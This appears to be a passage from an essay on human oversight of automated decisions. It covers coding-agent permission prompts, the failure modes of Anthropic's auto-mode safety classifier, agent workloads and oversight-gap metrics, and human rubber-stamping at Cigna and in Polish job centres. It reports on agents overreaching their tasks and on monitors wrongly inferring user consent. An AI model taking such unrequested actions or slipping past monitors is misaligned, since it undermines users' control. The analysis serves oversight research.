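The testers had little at stake because the projects weren't theirs. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers protecting their own systems might therefore do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. An overeager agent's real mistakes tend to look like sensible steps towards what the user asked for, so they are probably harder to spot.

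People did much better in a smaller experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and only about 6% of those the task required.

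Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and the decisions took less than two and a half minutes in total. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions, so participants never had a long run of harmless requests. Not all of the overreach was dangerous, and participants distinguished between cases. 27 of the 34 participants refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 4 refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The difference from Anthropic's result suggests that the 13.6% figure reflects the kind of prompt and the setting as well as the limits of human attention.

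Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells Claude Code and advertises that customers who adopted automatic approval produce about 25% more pull requests. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

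The classifier missed more in an earlier test on real actions. In March, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier had allowed about 9 of 52 overeager actions (17%) from Anthropic employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Users know what they meant better than any classifier can infer it, but a study of clearly dangerous commands gives them little chance to use that advantage. Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused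 them, so people do stop real mistakes, possibly including some of the nine that the classifier would have allowed.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. The manual sessions may therefore have involved riskier tasks.

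### Automatic approval as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted runs still started in manual mode.

In auto mode, reading files and editing code inside the project normally need no approval. The classifier compares riskier actions, such as shell commands, with what the user has asked for. Its input excludes the agent's own explanations, so they can't influence the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the March test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000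 real actions.

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on. In March, it wrote that the classifier was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company account of three customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each command by hand when working on live systems.

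This advice is compatible with the study, which measured people working through a stream of mostly routine prompts. Neither of Anthropic's comparisons measured how many dangerous commands an engineer would catch when reviewing a few commands on a system they know, with a clear idea of what could go wrong.

Even before the default changed, users tended to move away from approving each action as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with about 5% for new users.

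Anthropic interprets this as a change from approval to monitoring, and therefore argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Developers' accounts give some support to the idea that they supervise in several ways. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient more than perfect oversight.

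The rise in interruptions does not necessarily show greater vigilance. A user in manual mode can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, but a user who has turned prompts off has to interrupt, so some of the increase may be corrections that would have been refusals in manual mode. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also set harder tasks. Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises how small the increase was. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

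Monitoring also requires someone to be watching. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. The engineer once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Reviewing them could catch bad code, but it would come too late to stop a harmful command run overnight.

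### Redesigning the prompt

People's poor detection of problems can be a reason to take them out of routine approvals, as Anthropic has done, or to give them better conditions for reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues argue for better conditions. They say that current agents put the user in a role that nobody could perform well, and that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use weakens the skills that the role requires.

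Some proposals would make approval less automatic. Before a consequential step, the interface could offer a choice between alternatives instead of a single button, ask what assumption the approval depends on, or have users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Other proposals would reduce the number of decisions. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, and software could check whatever needs no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding sheer volume of output.

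Reducing the number of prompts is the easiest of these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, which confines the agent to an area where it can do little damage, cut prompts by 84%. A session with 100 prompts would then have 16, and the user would not reach the point where Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. But those testers caught only about 17% even when they were fresh, so a user who saw fewer prompts of the same kind would probably still miss most dangerous commands.

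A classifier could also select which actions a person reviews. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and that the classifier performs as it did in March. It would flag about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The reviewer would not see the other two dangerous actions, but about one in six of the actions they did see would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand, which might keep them more alert.

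Yan's experiment is a reason for caution about this design. In one group, an AI model approved 8 of the harmless actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% among participants who reviewed every action. The sessions may have been too short for reviewing fewer actions to help.

Letting people set rules in advance worked even worse. A third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. After adjustment, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that was asked to approve each action without rules.

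Mitchell and colleagues make their proposals in a position paper and do not test them on coding agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that tracking how carefully someone reviews is a form of workplace surveillance. They also recommend that an overseer should not benefit from approving the output. This is especially hard to apply to permission prompts, because the person answering them is usually the developer who wants the task finished.

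Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training agents on users' approvals could reward them for producing whatever looks fluent and easy to skim, because tired users tend to approve it. At the detection rate in Anthropic's study, about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would enter the training data marked as approved. They therefore want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing before training on them.

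## Human attention at an AI developer

*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, examines how heavy use of Claude agents has changed the work of Anthropic's employees, and concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck for what the agents produce. The study, which Anthropic published in October 2026, draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messaging patterns, hiring evaluations and interviews with 17 employees.

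A year earlier, employees described supervising Claude closely. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Respondents preferred to delegate tasks whose results were easy to check, and one praised Claude for anything "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to criticise code, which would weaken review even if they had as much time for it.

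### Agent hours and output

The agents' combined working hours first exceeded the employees' in March 2026, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By August, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a Korean summary of the full study, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research organisation alone.

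Wilmers and colleagues assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. At six agent hours per employee hour, that is 240 agent hours per employee per week, the equivalent of one or two agents running day and night. In research, the figure is 760 hours, or four to five agents.

The ratio depends on what counts as an agent hour. Wilmers and colleagues added up the time of subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, so ten subagents working for an hour on one request count as ten hours. They excluded waits of more than 30 minutes, but shorter waits may count as work. However, they included only interactive sessions that employees ran themselves, so the total leaves out agents that run automatically.

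Engineers were also making 5.1 times as many commits each as in December 2025. The company tripled in size within a year, so changes in staff could explain some of the increase. To isolate the effect of agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who did not, adjusting for each person's usual output and for monthly changes that affected everyone. Adopters added much more code after they adopted agents. However, engineers chose when to adopt them, as they did at the company that doubled its output.

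The extra code did not appear to be worse, since agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reverted than human-written code within the same person's work in the same month and directory. Deletion within 90 days is a broader test than a count of reverts, but it still requires somebody to notice a fault. The comparison would also miss a decline in the quality of both kinds of code, which one would expect if engineers had less time to review anything.

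### How long the reading would take

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They counted the output in tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time), converted each token to 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60) = tokens / 20,000

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the resulting hours for four groups of staff. Working backwards through the formula gives the number of tokens used to calculate each figure.

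| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week | Implied tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 8,480,000 |

Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading the AI output would take non-technical staff as a whole half the work week. An engineer would get through 9% of the output by doing nothing but reading for 40 hours a week, or about 2% by reading for eight.

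These figures could overstate or understate the review load. Agents write much that nobody needs to read, such as drafts they later replace. But 250 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and review takes longer. At the 400 lines an hour used earlier for code inspection, and assuming about ten tokens a line, a reviewer covers 4,000 tokens an hour instead of 20,000. If all the engineers' output were code, the 424 hours would become 2,120. If only a tenth of it were code that needed inspection, that tenth would still take 212 hours.

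Under any plausible assumption, engineers cannot review everything their agents write. Whether employees in the other departments can review enough depends on how much of the output matters. A marketing employee who needs to check only the final third of the text could read that part in four hours a week.

### Agents that wait

In interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The agents did little to help people decide which request to answer first. Hochstein quotes an engineer from the study who compared them to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. Triage, one of the three kinds of work in Naito's account of review, therefore falls to the employee.

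The 80% idle figure is weaker evidence of overload than it seems. Suppose an agent works for three hours in the afternoon and then waits twelve hours for its user to return the next morning. It has been idle for 80% of the session, though nobody was too busy to answer it. Unless the idle figure excludes long waits, as the count of agent hours does, it includes nights and weekends. Overload can also produce this figure. If five agents constantly need input and an employee can attend to only one at a time, each agent waits 80% of the time.

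Hochstein also objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does no computing, so it may cost the company very little. Waiting is often better for oversight, because an agent waiting in a queue is not taking unreviewed actions. Approving agents' actions automatically would cut idle time without adding any review, so a company trying to reduce idle time could easily weaken its oversight.

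There is separate evidence of a shortage in code review, which The Decoder describes as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. It relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that stays slow limits how much faster the whole job can get. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and that time doesn't shrink, the project can go at most five times faster, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. The growth in commits also adds to each engineer's review work. Someone who used to spend 10% of their time reviewing colleagues' code would need 51% to review 5.1 times as many commits of the same size equally closely.

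### Meta-work

Employees have responded by using Claude to manage other Claudes. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work, which includes writing reusable instructions for agents, planning and reviewing other agents' work, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting how to work with them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Hochstein reports that infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%, and gives examples such as "performance reviews" of agents and an agent that sorts other agents' requests.

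These percentages describe what people used Claude for, not how they spent their hours. An AI classifier assigned the categories from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. A staff survey from April 2026, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), offers some support, however. A fifth of the answers to an open question about how AI had changed daily work described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes.

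Meta-work reduces how much each person has to read, because a dashboard can summarise many sessions on one screen. In the terms used earlier, employees are moving from approval to monitoring. They depend on the dashboard to show them what needs attention, and they may use any time they save to run more agents. Meetings also take up time that could be spent on review. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown, and technical staff who manage nobody spend 16% more.

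All of this comes from one company, which supplied only aggregated figures, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. Anthropic may also benefit commercially from a finding that people hold agents back. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by three of the same researchers, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. The reorganisation is therefore less likely to be unique to Anthropic, but the companies are all its customers, and interviews cannot establish whether their staff have a similar amount to read.

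### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026, a month before the workforce study, Anthropic released measurements of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the measurements as a way to make that possible.

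Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Claude leads, rather than collaborates, when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. People may still review this work afterwards, so the figure does not measure how much goes unreviewed. But review probably takes longer when Claude leads, because a researcher who did not design an experiment knows less about what the result should look like and also has to judge whether the experiment was worth doing.

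Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* defines the oversight measure as the ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's systems. In general, software or a person can check an action before it happens and stop it if necessary, or check a record afterwards, when they can only repair any damage and try to prevent a repeat. With 240 agent hours a week for each employee, software has to do most of this checking.

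The share of actions checked measures coverage and should be reported with a detection rate. If checks cover 95% of harmful actions and recognise 60% of those as harmful, they catch 57% of all harmful actions. How many are caught in time to be stopped also matters.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. It intends to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

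### METR's outside assessment

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

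Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The central figure is well below the fivefold growth in commits. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that releases grew far less than coding activity.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding and the claim that human attention is the bottleneck could both be true, because a shortage of attention limits output only as long as people insist on reviewing it. The company that doubled its output did so partly by reviewing less. METR's estimate also rests largely on benchmark scores, which would not fall if researchers began checking less.

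Outside evaluators also have limited capacity. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who would have worked about 1,100 hours in eleven weeks. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, so at August's ratio its agents would have worked roughly nine million hours in the same period. METR therefore had to rely on summary data and on what employees chose to tell it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it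 plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI developers regularly track whether oversight keeps up as AI takes over research. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets:

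oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The gap between the review needed and the review done differs from coverage, which compares the review needed with the capacity available. Suppose a research team's output needs 100 hours of review a week, and its members have 60 hours available but use only 20. Coverage is 60%, but the gap is 80 hours. Hiring more reviewers would not close the gap unless the team also spent the added time on review. Chan and colleagues mention cost and negligence as reasons an organisation might leave capacity unused.

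Automation could widen or narrow the gap. It frees researchers from routine work, and agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored continuously, which human researchers would not accept. More capable systems may also make fewer errors. But agents produce more experiments and code to review, and their results may be harder to understand. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot a mistake. Faster progress also makes each decision more important, because the next model may be a bigger advance than the last.

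Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with the easiest measures to collect: how researchers divide their time, how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems have permission to do. Anthropic's meta-work figure is a rough version of the first, although it counts sessions rather than hours. Incidents in which an AI system subverts its developer's control take somewhat more effort to track.

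The most laborious proposal is a retrospective, in which a company re-examines AI-generated research for defects. It also comes closest to measuring a detection rate, because it can reveal errors that people approved. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. For example, a rise in both AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects would be more worrying than either change alone.

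Figures on the extent of automation are easier to find than figures on its oversight. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement that AI generates 50% of new code at Google, but this figure doesn't show how closely anyone reviews that code. They say there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Because companies may not want to publish such numbers, Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly releasing only industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect each company's secrets but could hide one developer whose oversight was falling behind.

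## Insurance denials and job-centre scores signed off by people

Long before AI agents, institutions asked employees to approve computer-generated decisions about other people, and in two cases a record of the checking became public. Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed denials that software had prepared. Clerks in Polish job centres could change the score used to sort unemployed people into groups. Neither system used AI in today's sense, since Cigna's software compared codes with a list and the Polish system added up points. But like people who review the output of newer systems, the doctors and clerks could either accept the result or take the trouble to disagree.

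### How Cigna's software sorted claims

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. Normally a nurse screens the claim and then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum, reported that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to deny them.

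Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that it thought justified each one. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked the procedure and diagnosis codes on each bill against that list. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically. If they didn't, the software put the claim in a batch of denials for a medical director to sign electronically. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who estimated to ProPublica that 50 claims took ten seconds.

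An internal presentation from 2014 shows why the doctors' time mattered. Cigna was considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the list, and later did. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost more than denying them saved, so the denials made financial sense only if doctors spent little time on them.

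A test can be necessary even when the codes don't match. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

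Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Patients with a good case are probably more likely to appeal than others, but if the overall rate were anywhere near 5%, appeals would still leave most mistakes uncorrected.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A later ProPublica article on a congressional inquiry into PxDx attributed the average to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases. Neither article explains how the spreadsheets measured time, for example whether timing began when a doctor opened a batch.

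At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Doctors could have reviewed only a small share of the claims carefully, even if they denied the rest instantly. Spending two minutes on each claim in just 1% of the cases would have taken all 100 hours.

The number of claims each doctor handled supports the same conclusion even without the timing data. The table uses ProPublica's totals for three medical directors and assumes 40 eight-hour working days in the two months.

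| Claims denied in two months | Denials per working day | Hours needed at 1.2 seconds each | Seconds available per claim if the doctor did nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 3,025 | 40 | 9.5 |
| More than 80,000 | 2,000 | 27 | 14 |
| More than 63,000 | 1,575 | 21 | 18 |

Even a doctor who spent every working hour on PxDx could not have opened a patient's file, read it and compared it with Cigna's policy in 9.5 seconds. The totals are themselves uncertain because they rely on former Cigna doctors' statements that a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx" counted denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the column.

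These figures show that the doctors were not reviewing individual cases, but not how many of the denials were wrong. Depending on the quality of the list of codes, denials made without a doctor could be mostly correct or include thousands of mistakes. Neither ProPublica's articles nor Cigna's replies give a detection rate or the number of proposed denials that doctors declined to sign.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

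In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna defends PxDx as a quick way to pay doctors. Cigna says the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and issues denials that make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. According to Cigna, the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Cigna adds that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and that doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a denied claim.

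Most of this concerns how much harm the denials do. No doctor sees the 94% of claims, so that figure is not evidence about human review. Medical directors received only the remaining 6%. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports Cigna's statement that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim, in groups of at most 50. That limit is consistent with the former doctor's account of clicking through 50 at a time, and it does not restrict how many groups a doctor can sign in an hour.

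In a press release, Cigna (2023) also describes PxDx as software but "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna is right that it isn't AI, but a procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

When ProPublica asked about its first report, Cigna listed four mischaracterisations, none of which concerned the 1.2 seconds. Two Cigna members sued in California in July 2023, and their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the figure with ProPublica as its source, so the complaint is not independent evidence for it. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies the whole paragraph containing the figure without offering another number. It admits using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

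The most important ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plaintiffs said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that doctors used the system to deny claims, and that this was enough. The court held that a plan with this wording doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

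In interpreting the contract, the court rejected the idea that a signature alone could count as a doctor's decision. It made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did because, as is usual at this stage, it was assuming that the plaintiffs' account was true. Three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never handled their insurance claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

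According to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a filing by both sides, two plaintiffs remained by August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members, and the court had set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. The documents and depositions may eventually establish how Cigna timed its doctors.

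### What California requires of the reviewer

In 2024, California passed Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which addresses automated insurance denials. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, and its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024) cites news reports of health plans using algorithms to refuse necessary care. The law took effect in January 2025. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) describes it as a ban on denials made solely by AI.

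The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) is worded more strictly. Software may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may make that decision, and must do it "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. The rule covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by disputing which of these it uses. It also covers reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx operates.

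The law therefore requires more than a reviewer's name, though a denial sent to a doctor must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A name alone is a weak safeguard. The letter refusing to pay for van Terheyden's blood test carried the signature of a medical director who had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

SB 1120 gives insurers at most five business days to review an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one and 30 days for a review after treatment. It sets no minimum time per case and no limit on the number of cases per reviewer, which leaves insurers to decide L, the time needed for a proper review.

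If five minutes is a reasonable time to read a simple file, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have needed 25,000 hours of review instead of 100. That is two months of full-time work for 78 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors and would not be efficient.

A minimum review time would be easy to evade, since a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. A log of which files the doctor opened would be harder to explain away, because a doctor can't consider a medical history without looking at it. SB 1120 does not require insurers to record either review times or the files opened. California's regulator may inspect the software, must examine compliance during its periodic surveys of each health plan, and can fine a plan for each failure. But to prove that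 a reviewer did not review and consider a case, the regulator would need something like Cigna's own scorecards, and an insurer that kept none would be harder to catch.

Regulators elsewhere had already interpreted general duties of care similarly. Maryland's law requires an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible when assessing each case. The state's insurance administration told ProPublica that medical directors would struggle to comply if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

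### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

The Polish government introduced its profiling system in 2014 to sort everyone registered as unemployed by what it called their employment potential. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer and entered the answers. The system combined these with demographic data such as age and scored each item from 0 to 8 points. The total determined which of three profiles the person received, and the profile determined what help they could apply for.

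The interview recorded little about a person's circumstances. Its questions sounded open but accepted only preset answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. When clerks asked about the main obstacle to finding work, they had to choose from 22 options. The system put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and that they had no right to appeal.

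The safeguard was that clerks could change a profile if it seemed wrong, but they reportedly did so in about 0.6% of cases. Accounts of the scheme attribute this to a lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the computer's score was more objective than the clerk's opinion.

An override rate of 0.6% is suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence than Cigna's 1.2 seconds. As with the Spanish police and VioGén, its meaning depends on how often the system was wrong. If the system put 10% of people in the wrong profile, clerks corrected at most 6% of its mistakes, but if it was wrong about only 0.6%, they could have corrected every one. A very low error rate is hard to believe, because the scoring was crude and people's lives are complicated. But the rate would be difficult to measure, because someone would have to decide which profile was right for each person. They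 could track who in each profile found work, but the profile also affected the help people received, and therefore their chances of finding work.

The override rate may also miss some of the clerks' disagreement. Clerks conducted the interview, so one who expected an unhelpful profile could have picked a different answer from the 22 and obtained another score, which the system would have recorded as accepted. A low override rate can therefore come from clerks who never question a score or from clerks who have learned to steer it. Steering would at least have involved someone's judgement, but it would also have misled supervisors about how well the scoring worked.

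The three reported reasons would need different remedies. More staff would help clerks who had no time to think about a score, but would do little for those who feared their supervisors. Clerks who trusted the score above their own opinion were showing automation bias, and might have accepted it just as readily with more time. The override rate can't show how common each reason was.

Unemployed people had no right of appeal, so they had no formal way to make the clerk look again. The Polish digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon studied the scheme using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It called for a right of appeal and a firmer legal basis than internal regulations. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have set out in statute what data the system could use, instead of leaving it to a minister. The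 tribunal did not have to decide whether clerks were checking the scores. Its ruling led the government to abandon profiling in 2019.

### The effort of disagreeing

Approving a computer's decision usually takes less work than rejecting it. Under PxDx, a doctor who spent five minutes on one patient's file could have signed 1,500 denials in that time, at the speed the former Cigna doctor described. The monthly scorecard would have shown the delay.

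The UK Home Office appears to have built a difference of this kind into the rules of Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool for immigration officials. In a decision by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office describes IPIC as a set of business rules that select records meeting certain conditions and recommend which immigration action to consider next. Its stated aim is to save staff time searching for cases.

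Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Training materials mention a tool's recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. A rejection also stays open to change for longer than an acceptance.

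A simple calculation shows how the duty to explain affects a conscientious official. Let p be the official's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose the official values stopping a wrong recommendation at b, regards rejecting a correct one as a loss of h, and finds writing the explanation a burden of c. Rejecting is worthwhile only if

p × b − (1 − p) × h > c

If b and h are both 1 and no explanation is required, the official rejects the recommendation whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If giving an explanation is half as bad as making a mistake (c = 0.5), the official rejects it only when at least 75% sure it is wrong. If c reaches 1, the official never rejects it. Officials don't actually do this calculation. c also rises when they have a backlog to clear or a target to meet, so the same rule discourages disagreement most when officials are busiest.

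The extra work also adds up over a day. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations, six of them are wrong, and explaining each rejection takes ten minutes. If the official catches all six, explaining them takes an hour that a colleague who accepts everything can spend on other cases. A manager who compares only the number of cases completed will think the colleague is the better worker.

Requiring an explanation when someone overrides a system discourages careless or prejudiced decisions and helps the people who maintain the rules find errors in them. Requiring one for acceptances as well would make accepting and rejecting equally laborious, but at ten minutes each, 60 explanations would take ten hours and the tool would no longer save any time. Officials would probably paste in a standard sentence. A less burdensome change would let officials reject with a brief reason from a list and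 write in full only when a supervisor asks, which lowers c without adding work to every acceptance.

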